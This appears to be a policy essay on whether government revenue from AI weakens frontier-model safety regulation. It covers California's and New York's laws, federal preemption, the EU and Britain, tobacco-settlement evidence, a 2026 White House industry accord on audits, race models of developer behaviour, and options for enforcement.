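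In 2026 Governor Newsom of California went further. Early in September he signed a law under which the state will certify independent organisations to check AI models for safety risks. On 18 September his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave state agencies two months to advise on stronger laws. The agencies were to consider placing outside auditors inside the companies, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and making developers report more kinds of incident. The bill he vetoed in 2024 had also required a kill switch.

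Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes the change to public alarm about that year's attacks by AI agents. She also notes that Newsom is likely to run for president in 2028. At the end of the month he signed more AI laws, including one that makes gene synthesis companies check their customers and the genetic material they send out (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

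The agencies' advice appeared in November with the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of an AI system they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

California's dependence on AI grew over the same two years. In January 2026 Governor Newsom credited the AI boom with a projected windfall of $42 billion over three years, according to Capitol Weekly's *Newsom betting big on AI*. The state's rules became stricter as revenue rose, which suggests that revenue was not the main influence on them. Newsom's veto message, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) and his 2026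 order all mention that California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies.

The latest steps warrant caution because the order only asked for advice, the certification scheme will not accept applications before 2027, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor will have to get the stricter measures passed and deal with any loss of revenue.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York is a useful comparison because no frontier developer has its headquarters there, and the state relies on Wall Street for much of its income tax. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53.

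| Bill | Rule on releasing a dangerous model | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | No release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | Developers must follow the safety framework they publish | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it | No release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat |
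| RAISE Act, as rewritten | Developers must follow the safety framework they publish | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

New York's AI law is only slightly stricter than California's. Developers must report a serious incident to New York within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. If revenue from AI companies explained the weakness of California's law, New York's should be much stricter.

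But the two laws are not independent, because Hochul wanted New York's rules to match California's. If California weakened its law to protect its revenue, New York may have copied the weaker rules. New York also has some stake in the AI boom, because rising AI shares increase bankers' bonuses.

In both states, the legislature passed a strong bill and the governor blocked or softened it. This fits the hypothesis that governments regulate AI less when they gain from it, since a governor has to propose a balanced budget. But the pattern could also arise because lobbyists can concentrate on a single person, or because a governor who hopes for higher office needs donors across the country.

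### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government has spent more effort on stopping state AI laws than on passing its own. In 2025, the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate then rejected. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) listed the House vote among the technology industry's gains in Washington. Republicans tried again in November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

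In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from some states. California had the most to lose because it regulates AI more than any other state (The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025)). The privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal attempt since then to override state AI laws, and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)).

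Overriding state laws would not necessarily make developers less careful, because a federal law could be stricter than the laws it replaced. The 2025 proposals to override state laws offered almost nothing in their place. A June 2026 draft House bill would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states for three years from regulating model development (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, but a safety group said it did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

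In September, Senate negotiators wrote a stricter draft, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also have overridden state laws, but it would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power that neither California nor New York has.

These drafts may show only the concessions that supporters of a ban had to offer after they lost in the Senate. Still, like California, Congress moved towards stricter rules while AI companies were becoming more valuable. The president did not, and the safety commitments he agreed with developers that month were voluntary.

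### The European Union and Britain

The European Union seems to fit the hypothesis. It has the strictest law and few frontier developers, of which Mistral in France is the best known. Since August 2025 its AI Act has placed binding duties on companies that make general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. But the EU had stricter privacy laws than the United States long before either had an AI industry to protect, so the small size of its industry may not explain its strictness on AI.

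Differences within the EU are more informative. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. France had a developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha, but Italy took the same position without a comparable developer. The final law still contained binding rules.

The EU has since delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, which were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence about how Europe treats frontier developers.

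A government may relax its rules to attract an industry it does not yet have. German authorities have discussed withdrawing laws to remain attractive to technology companies, according to Birhane, Angius and colleagues in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). The hypothesis that governments gaining from AI regulate it less is more plausible if expected gains count as well as present ones, but it is also harder to test, because nearly every government hopes to gain from AI.

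Britain earns far less from frontier AI developers than California does, yet it has no law on them, which fits poorly with the idea that governments regulate AI less when they gain more from it. The Labour Party promised a law in 2024, and a parliamentary committee asked for one again in September 2026. In late November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and indicated that such principles should come before a British bill.

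There is a good argument for seeking an international agreement before passing a British bill. Most frontier developers are American, and a British rule would not slow their rivals in China, so an international agreement could achieve much more. The argument also suits a government that wants investment, because the agreement may never come, and then neither would the bill. Britain could show that it was serious by drafting the bill while it negotiated.

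### Other explanations

#### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies that expect a rule to cost them money can spend some of that money trying to stop it. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California State Senate press release quoted Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the bill, who blamed the power of a "deep pocketed tech industry". OpenAI praised Newsom for his commitment to California's leading role in AI (Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024)).

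The industry has also begun to spend heavily on elections. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

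Lobbying explains the outcome in New York better than revenue does, because companies can lobby in a state where they pay little tax. But lobbying did not stop California's SB 53. Lobbying and revenue may work together, since a governor is easier to persuade when the state budget depends on the industry's share prices.

#### Rivalry with China

Kuang reports that President Trump wants to speed up AI development because of competition from China. That competition would give the federal government a reason to avoid strict rules even if it collected no tax from AI companies. The competition explains much less about the governors. Newsom's veto message mentions national security but not China, and he has asked for stricter rules while the competition continues.

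#### The belief that rules are premature

An official who thinks nobody yet understands the danger well enough to write a good law should become more willing to regulate as evidence arrives. Newsom's record fits this well. In his veto message he called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and asked for more evidence. He signed SB 53 after an expert group reported, and issued the 2026 order after the AI agents' attacks.

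The attacks also frightened voters. Brookings had predicted in May 2025 that a public backlash would reverse the industry's political gains, as problems with earlier technologies had led people to demand regulation. In 2026 Newsom may have learned something about AI, or only about public opinion. Either way, his reasons for acting came to outweigh the state's interest in growth.

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) also gave the absence of national standards as a reason for signing the bill, writing that California could provide a model for the country. He asked legislators to bring the state's rules into line with any federal standards that were at least as protective.

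#### Lack of expertise

Governments often depend on the industry to explain the technology they regulate. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, to help lead the expert group. Li had publicly opposed the bill, and her start-up had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). The group nevertheless recommended transparency rules and whistleblower protections, which became the core of SB 53.

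A shortage of independent experts can delay a law even if officials do not care about revenue, as the EU's unfinished standards show. But that shortage cannot explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have given California more expertise of its own by creating a state board to oversee frontier models.

### What a count of news stories can measure

Birhane and colleagues tried to map how AI companies influence the governments that should regulate them, and listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture. Some are familiar, such as lobbying and the "revolving door", in which people move between government and industry jobs. Others are much broader, such as exaggerated claims about what AI can do or a government repeating the industry's arguments.

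They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Two researchers read each article and settled their disagreements by discussion. The most common justification, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers also found ten cases of the revolving door: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France, where a former digital minister became a Mistral adviser and shareholder.

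These figures do not measure how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues say they were not meant to. The totals depend heavily on the mix of articles chosen. They drew 25 from a collection that experts had put together while discussing capture, and the other 75 from Reuters' coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones.

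Journalists also report what they can find out and what their readers care about. If ten newspapers describe one private meeting between a minister and a chief executive, a count of articles includes that meeting ten times, while meetings that remain secret are left out. Successful lobbying may be especially hard to count, because newspapers seldom report that a minister has quietly dropped a bill before publication.

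Another problem with the broad definitions is that an article will rarely show whether an official who says regulation stifles innovation took the idea from a lobbyist or reached it independently. The researchers often disagreed at first. The two readers had no mechanism in common for 35 of the 100 articles and agreed completely on only 21.

The study cannot support its conclusion that capture is an emergency, because it does not compare captured governments with others or examine whether their laws were weaker. It is more useful as a list of things to look for.

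### What happened with tobacco

Tobacco offers better evidence on whether revenue weakens regulation, because researchers have had decades to study it. In 1998 the largest American cigarette makers settled lawsuits by 46 states, which had sued because smoking made their citizens ill. The companies agreed to pay the states every year indefinitely, in amounts that rise and fall with cigarette sales, so the settlement gave the states a financial interest in continued smoking.

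Cary Gross and colleagues reported in 2002 that the average state had received about $28 per resident from the tobacco settlement in 2001 and spent 6% of it on programmes to reduce smoking. Tobacco-growing states spent $1.20 per resident on these programmes, while other states spent $3.81. The comparison cannot show how much of this gap reflects the state's interest in tobacco revenue and how much reflects the interests of tobacco farmers.

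In 2014, Jayani Jayawardhana and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the money. They compared each state with itself in four years between 1999 and 2006, so lasting differences such as a tradition of tobacco farming could not explain the result. When a state's settlement payments per resident were higher, its tobacco controls tended to be weaker. Something else may have changed in those states at the same time, but the result is what one would expect if officials were protecting their revenue.

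State officials have openly cited revenue as their reason for helping a tobacco company in court. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay smokers $10.1 billion, and to post a $12 billion bond if it wanted to appeal. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next payment to the states. Attorneys general from more than 30 states asked the court to reduce the bond, and the judge did. There is no equally clear case of an official weakening an AI safety rule to protect tax revenue.

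Even after the settlement, many states banned smoking in restaurants and bars and raised cigarette taxes several times. One reason is that a cigarette tax can improve health and raise revenue at the same time. If a state doubles its tax from $1 to $2 a pack and sales fall from 100 million packs to 85 million, it collects $170 million instead of $100 million. A rule that makes AI developers test their models for longer does not raise revenue in this way.

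AI differs from tobacco in other ways that make the conflict worse. Smokers' illnesses cost the states money every year, while the worst accidents from AI have not happened and might mostly harm people elsewhere. An AI developer can also move its well-paid staff to another state, whereas a cigarette company cannot move its customers. The state would lose the staff's income tax, even though the developer would not escape a law like SB 1047, which would have covered companies that did business in California wherever they were based.

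The settlement payments, however, were a separate budget item tied directly to sales of a harmful product. Revenue from AI is mixed with other income tax, and a safer model might earn just as much. Officials may therefore feel less pressure to protect any particular model than they felt to protect Philip Morris.

### How to tell whether revenue is the cause

A simple comparison of regulation in places with more and less AI tax revenue would be misleading, because weak rules may attract companies and so raise revenue. Places with large AI companies also have more lobbyists, AI jobs and voters who own technology shares, all of which could affect regulation independently of tax revenue.

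A better comparison would be between states with similar industries but different taxes. Washington State is home to Microsoft and Amazon, which pay employees partly in shares, but it has long had no tax on wages. California taxes such pay at some of the highest rates in the country. If tax revenue makes governments reluctant to regulate, California should be more reluctant than Washington, whereas the two should be about equally reluctant if the cause is jobs and lobbying.

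Researchers would also have to allow for differences that existed before the boom. Suppose they scored the strictness of each state's AI rules from 0 to 10, and Washington and California both scored 2 in 2022. By 2027 Washington scores 7 and California 5. Because both states were exposed to the same accidents and warnings, the two-point gap would be an estimate of the effect of revenue. Two states are too few to trust, since a single governor could account for the gap, so a convincing study would need many such pairs. Washington could also distort the comparison by leaving regulation to California.

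Changes over time could help show whether revenue affects regulation if something altered a state's revenue without altering much else. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 will probably cause a sudden increase in California's income tax revenue, but a new governor takes office two months later, so nobody could tell which had caused a change in policy. A crash in AI shares would be no easier to interpret, because it would leave the companies with less to spend on lobbying, and a state with a large deficit might try harder to protect its remaining revenue.

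The cleanest test of whether fiscal dependence weakens regulation would be a state that stopped spending its extra revenue from the AI boom. If California had to put all its extra revenue from stock pay into reserves, its schools and hospitals would no longer depend on the boom, while the companies, their lobbyists and the dangers of their models stayed the same. If the state then passed stricter safety rules than similar states that still spent the money, fiscal dependence would be the most likely reason for its earlier reluctance to regulate. Internal advice from finance officials could be more direct evidence, particularly if it showed that they had estimated how much tax revenue a safety bill would cost the state and that the governor had changed the bill as a result.

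## Which rules would change what developers have reason to do

Developers have reason to skimp on safety because they gain from being first, other people would bear most of the harm, and outsiders can seldom check their assurances. A government that is willing to regulate AI will achieve little unless its rules change at least one of these conditions, even if those rules require many reports.

People prefer different remedies depending on what they think is wrong. Those who trust the profit motive want developers to pay for more of the harm they cause, through the courts or compulsory insurance. Those who blame competition want a rule on the speed of development that applies to all developers. Those who think the warnings about AI are a sales pitch want someone other than the companies to write any such rule. The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises.

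### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which also train models, did not sign.

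The two-page text describes four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. It watches for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure its models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
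4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The accord contained no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates with the White House's AI task force in December.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
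| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish and no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In a passage Gan quotes, the signatories wrote that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

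The accord could make assurances more credible, but each company chooses its own auditor and need not publish the results, so it has little reason to choose a strict auditor over a lenient one. In the earlier example of 200 developers, a pass from a lenient auditor was little better evidence than the company's own word. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

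The accord hardly changes who pays for harm. It might do so indirectly, because an auditor's written warning would help a victim prove that the company knew about a fault. But that also gives the company a reason to prefer auditors who write few warnings.

A voluntary agreement was at least quick, and it may matter most for the companies that had done the least on safety. Anthropic already had outside evaluators on its premises, whereas xAI had failed the outside reviewers' grading in July. The agreement's lack of penalties may also matter less than it seems, since Trump showed in the Pentagon dispute that he could punish a developer without a new law. In that case, however, the government punished the developer for keeping limits on its models.

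### Requiring more safety work

Gan applied the three-developer race model to the accord and concluded that it would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much by speeding up. The accord's audits might lead developers to put more effort into safety. Gan therefore calculated what would happen if every developer had to devote a larger fixed share of its computing power to safety than the 5% in the original model.

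| Rule | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 75% |
| Every developer spends 10% on safety | 59% | 67.5% |
| Every developer spends 25% on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| One developer slows to the common-rule pace | 0.06%, with its two rivals at 35% | 57% |
| Common rule on speed | 0.06% | 6% |

Even with five times as much computing power for safety, the chance of catastrophe is above one half, partly because developers respond by racing faster. When models are safer, going faster adds less danger, so developers have less reason to hold back. By Gan's equations, the risk would have been about 46% if developers had stayed at 50% research, so their extra speed cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Most of the remaining danger comes from the original speed, which the rule does not limit. Adding a common speed rule to the 25% requirement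 would lower the risk to 4%.

Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If developers learned 25% more from each month of it, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at their original speed, but only to 66% once they sped up.

Developers in Gan's model can use 25% of their computing power for safety and 75% for research, leaving nothing for customers, because the model leaves out what customers pay them. Real developers who did this would go bankrupt. If they kept the 45% that customers received in the original model, research would have to fall to 30%, and the risk would be about 36% under the same equations. A requirement to use more computing power for safety could therefore slow the race after all, by leaving less for research.

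The 25% requirement would be hard to enforce, though. Much safety work also makes a model more useful, so a developer could meet the requirement by relabelling work it was already doing. An inspector would have to decide whether training a model to follow instructions counted as safety or product development.

Developers in Gan's model also cannot react to one another, unlike those in Fudenberg and Koh's. Auditors might make mutual restraint possible if they told rivals how fast a company was moving, but the accord has them report to the company's own board.

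### One developer's restraint

When one of Gan's three developers slows to the common-rule pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is only 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves, but it is large for one company. Most of it comes from the developer's own models, which accounted for a third of the risk. If its rivals had not reacted at all, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61%.

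No company that depended on investors would volunteer for this, because it would finish about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1% chance of the prize. A developer that made a milder sacrifice, cutting research from 50% to 10%, would finish about ten months late, and its chance of the prize would fall from 33% to 19%. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 68%, so each developer's chance of surviving to enjoy its profits would rise from 25% to 32%. By Gan's equations, the developer would end up only about 2% worse off. But only a company that believed the original 75% estimate would see it that way, and one that thought catastrophe unlikely would mainly notice the lost customers.

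In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, according to UChicago News. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with their existing businesses, but speed up if the prize is comparatively small.

Either way, rivals have to believe the commitment, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause has probably made that harder. Experts told Fortune (2026) that this lack of credibility is why developers wanted neutral guidance backed by the government.

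### Publishing every discovery

Gan also found that the race would end, even without a limit on anyone's speed, if every developer published all its discoveries about making models more capable as soon as it made them. A developer that spent more on research would then help its rivals as much as itself, so it could not get ahead. Its research would also make every company's models more dangerous, including its own, so it could no longer leave most of the added danger to others. Developers would slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

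Publication removes the reason to race only if it is immediate and complete. A developer that published after three months would have a three-month lead, and one that kept its best ideas secret would still be racing. Releasing a finished model for others to download is not enough, because its developer has already had the advantage of building it first. Publishing safety research or audit results may be useful, but it would not remove the reason to race either.

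One difficulty is that published discoveries also reach people outside the agreement. A foreign developer could use them without sharing its own, and a terrorist group could use some of them. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the calculation and treats full publication as an ideal against which to compare real policies. An inspector would also find it hard to prove that a company was hiding an idea, because employees can carry ideas in their heads.

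### An industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, to test frontier models. That authority is a private organisation, supervised by a federal agency, which most American stockbroking firms must join. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. By mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited by Rubio-Licht. The talks had begun before that month's alarm about AI safety.

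Such a body could make assurances more credible because a developer could not choose a lenient tester. It could also reduce the gain from speed if every developer had to pass the same tests before releasing a model. In the earlier example of two companies, each loses much less from a month of testing if its rival has to do it too.

The same example shows the weakness of letting the industry write its own rules. The two companies would agree to one month of testing but refuse the second, which would be worthwhile for society but not for them. Stockbrokers face a similar temptation when they write their own rules, which is one reason a federal agency has to approve those rules. An AI industry body would need a comparable supervisor to require the second month. It would also need a law making membership compulsory, because otherwise a developer that disliked its decision could leave.

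Musk suggested a variant in which companies, including three or four leading Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. A rival would have the expertise and, unlike an auditor hoping for another contract, no wish to be lenient. But it would have a motive to exaggerate the faults it found and to copy whatever it admired.

OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that finance and aviation have repeatedly shown the limits of outside assessments. For example, the American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees approve much of the design of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

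#### The problem of market power

When competitors agree to delay their products, competition authorities usually suspect a cartel. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so they could slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

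Suspicion of safety agreements between companies is reasonable. Companies could use them to postpone expensive research, keep prices high and shut out newcomers, and customers could not easily tell. The companies would also have no reason to consider what customers lose by waiting. A general exemption for these agreements would protect even delays that made nobody safer.

AI companies may not need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. The lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which officials weigh the benefits of certain joint research and standards work against the harm to competition. Under such rules, companies could agree on tests while still competing on price. An agreement to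 slow development would carry more legal risk, and a government that wanted a slowdown could impose it directly instead of letting the companies negotiate it in private.

### Binding limits with outside verification

A speed rule that applies to all developers directly affects how much each gains from being first. Amodei has proposed one such rule, under which developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. If there were six more generations of models, as Häggström assumed, the waits would add 12 to 18 months. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe was still 47% under a common rule that added 12 months.

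A waiting period is fairly easy to check, since an inspector only needs to know when a developer finished one model and when it first used that model to build another. Defining what counts as a new model is difficult, because a developer that updates its model every week could claim that no update amounts to a new one.

Some campaigners want much stricter limits. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Miotti urged governments to act before another warning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement would cover any cluster as powerful as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At about $30,000 a chip, such a cluster would cost less than half a million dollars, so the rules would apply to many universities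 and small companies as well as the frontier developers.

A technical body would track chips, evaluate models and monitor restricted research. Chips are much easier to track than ideas, because very few factories can make the best ones. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would approve inspections of suspected violations. But its decisions would have to be unanimous, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres.

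The usual objection is that developers in countries outside the agreement would continue and overtake its members. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that not every country has to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter development elsewhere. This reply is convincing only if the coalition includes China, which has its own chipmakers. Members would also have to keep trusting each other for years while inspectors learned a good deal about their most secret computing sites.

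#### What a delay would cost everyone else

A delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he asked for a slowdown in the same essay. Suppose that once AI arrived, it would prevent 10 million deaths a year, about a sixth of all deaths. A year's delay would then mean 10 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about an eighth of a percentage point (10 million out of 8 billion).

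Anyone who takes a 10% risk of extinction seriously will think a year's delay is worth it if it cuts the risk to 9%, but someone who puts the risk at 0.1% will not think the delay is worth it even if it removes the risk entirely. People therefore disagree about limits largely because they disagree about how great the danger is and whether developers would learn anything useful in the extra time.

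The loss of benefits is a stronger argument against some limits than others. People could still use existing models for medical research during Amodei's waiting period, while MIRI's threshold would restrict many of the computers they might use for that research.

### Fewer competitors

Governments could instead reduce the number of developers in the race. In Gan's main results, two racing developers are less likely to cause a catastrophe than three. A single developer would have no rival to beat and would bear the whole risk to the industry's profits, so it would accept a month of delay on the same terms as it would under a rule that applied to all developers.

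In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, limits on computing power can backfire. Dziuda therefore suggests public policies that "limit the number of competitors and then offer support" so that the remaining companies have room for safety as well.

A monopolist would be under less pressure to hurry, but it could also charge more and neglect faults that would have lost it customers in a competitive market. The argument that profit rewards safety depends on customers being able to leave for a more careful supplier. If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, a company that alone controlled the best models might also be too powerful for a government to discipline.

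A merged AI developer would be harder to regulate than a city's water company, which supporters of consolidation could cite as a monopoly whose prices governments already regulate. AI developers change their products every few months, and regulators understand AI less well than they understand water supply. Chinese developers would also keep racing if the American ones merged, but with one American competitor to watch instead of three.

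Developers could also combine their efforts voluntarily. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. This promise would be expensive to keep for a company whose shareholders had invested to share in the profits from winning that competition.

### A public development project

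A government could also build advanced AI itself, with a mandate to put safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a project could help, partly by offering a safer route to the technology and partly by encouraging private companies to be more cautious. UChicago News reports that Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea. A public project would not need to show investors higher revenue each quarter, and it could publish safety research that no company wants to pay for because rivals would use it for free.

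It is less clear why private companies would slow down. They would worry about losing to the project only if it had a chance of winning, and a project that put safety first would probably be behind. If its government then gave it more chips and told it to catch up, the project would become another competitor, and the companies might race even harder.

Governments also want AI for reasons other than safety. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove limits on military use, and a public laboratory under the same officials would have been less able to refuse. A project that was run by scientists with fixed terms and barred from military work would be safer in this respect, but a government in a hurry could more easily ignore it.

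The best use of public money may therefore be a project that only studies how to control advanced models and test other people's, instead of trying to win the race to build them. Such a project could reduce the danger without giving anyone reason to fear its success. But it would need access to the companies' best models, either by law or with their consent.

### Who would enforce a rule

A common rule needs an enforcer, but the US government gains from the industry's growth. A draft order of May 2026 would have given officials 90 days to examine the most advanced models before release. After objections from the industry and David Sacks, the version Trump signed weeks later allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land (2026). Newsday (2026) reports that Trump had postponed signing an earlier version because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, and that developers may decline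 to take part in the reviews.

In August the government and the largest developers agreed on a voluntary framework, which the administration kept private. Smaller developers objected, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked for the framework to be made public, arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. If a rule is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials enforce it.

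The task force that agreed the accord's deadlines has the same mixture of interests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who took part in the dispute with Anthropic. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission also helps to lead it (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*). That could be useful because the commission can already act against companies that deceive the public. If a developer falsely claimed that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the commission could probably pursue the developer without a new AI law. But the commission would have to choose to act, and the vice president has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

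#### Separating the regulator from the owner

The Minerals Management Service, another federal regulator, had a conflict of interest like the Atomic Energy Commission's. Until 2010 it both collected the government's revenue from offshore oil and enforced safety on the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers that year, the government gave revenue collection, leasing and safety enforcement to separate bodies.

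If the government takes shares in AI developers, it could separate the two roles from the start:

- A public fund would hold the shares, and the safety regulator would have no part in managing it or in spending its returns.
- The regulator's budget would come from a fixed charge on developers, so that it did not shrink when a delay reduced their sales.
- The fund could not see the regulator's confidential findings, and would have no vote on whether to release a model.
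- The regulator would publish its decisions and reasons, and a court could review them.

The fund could also hold shares across the whole economy instead of in one company. If a safety rule cut AI developers' value by 10%, a $50 billion stake in a single developer would lose $5 billion, while a $50 billion fund with a tenth of its money in AI developers would lose $500 million. The broader fund would also benefit if the rule prevented an accident that would have damaged other businesses.

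Even after separation, both bodies would answer to the same president, who could appoint a compliant regulator or pressure an independent one. Separation would also not remove the government's interest in the taxes developers pay.

Having more than one enforcer would help, because states and injured people could still take a developer to court if the White House held back for the sake of growth. A federal law that overrode state rules would remove some of those enforcers, so its own regulator would need to be much more independent to compensate. Under a treaty, rival governments would have the strongest motive to catch each other's violations, since each would lose if the other sped up development in secret.
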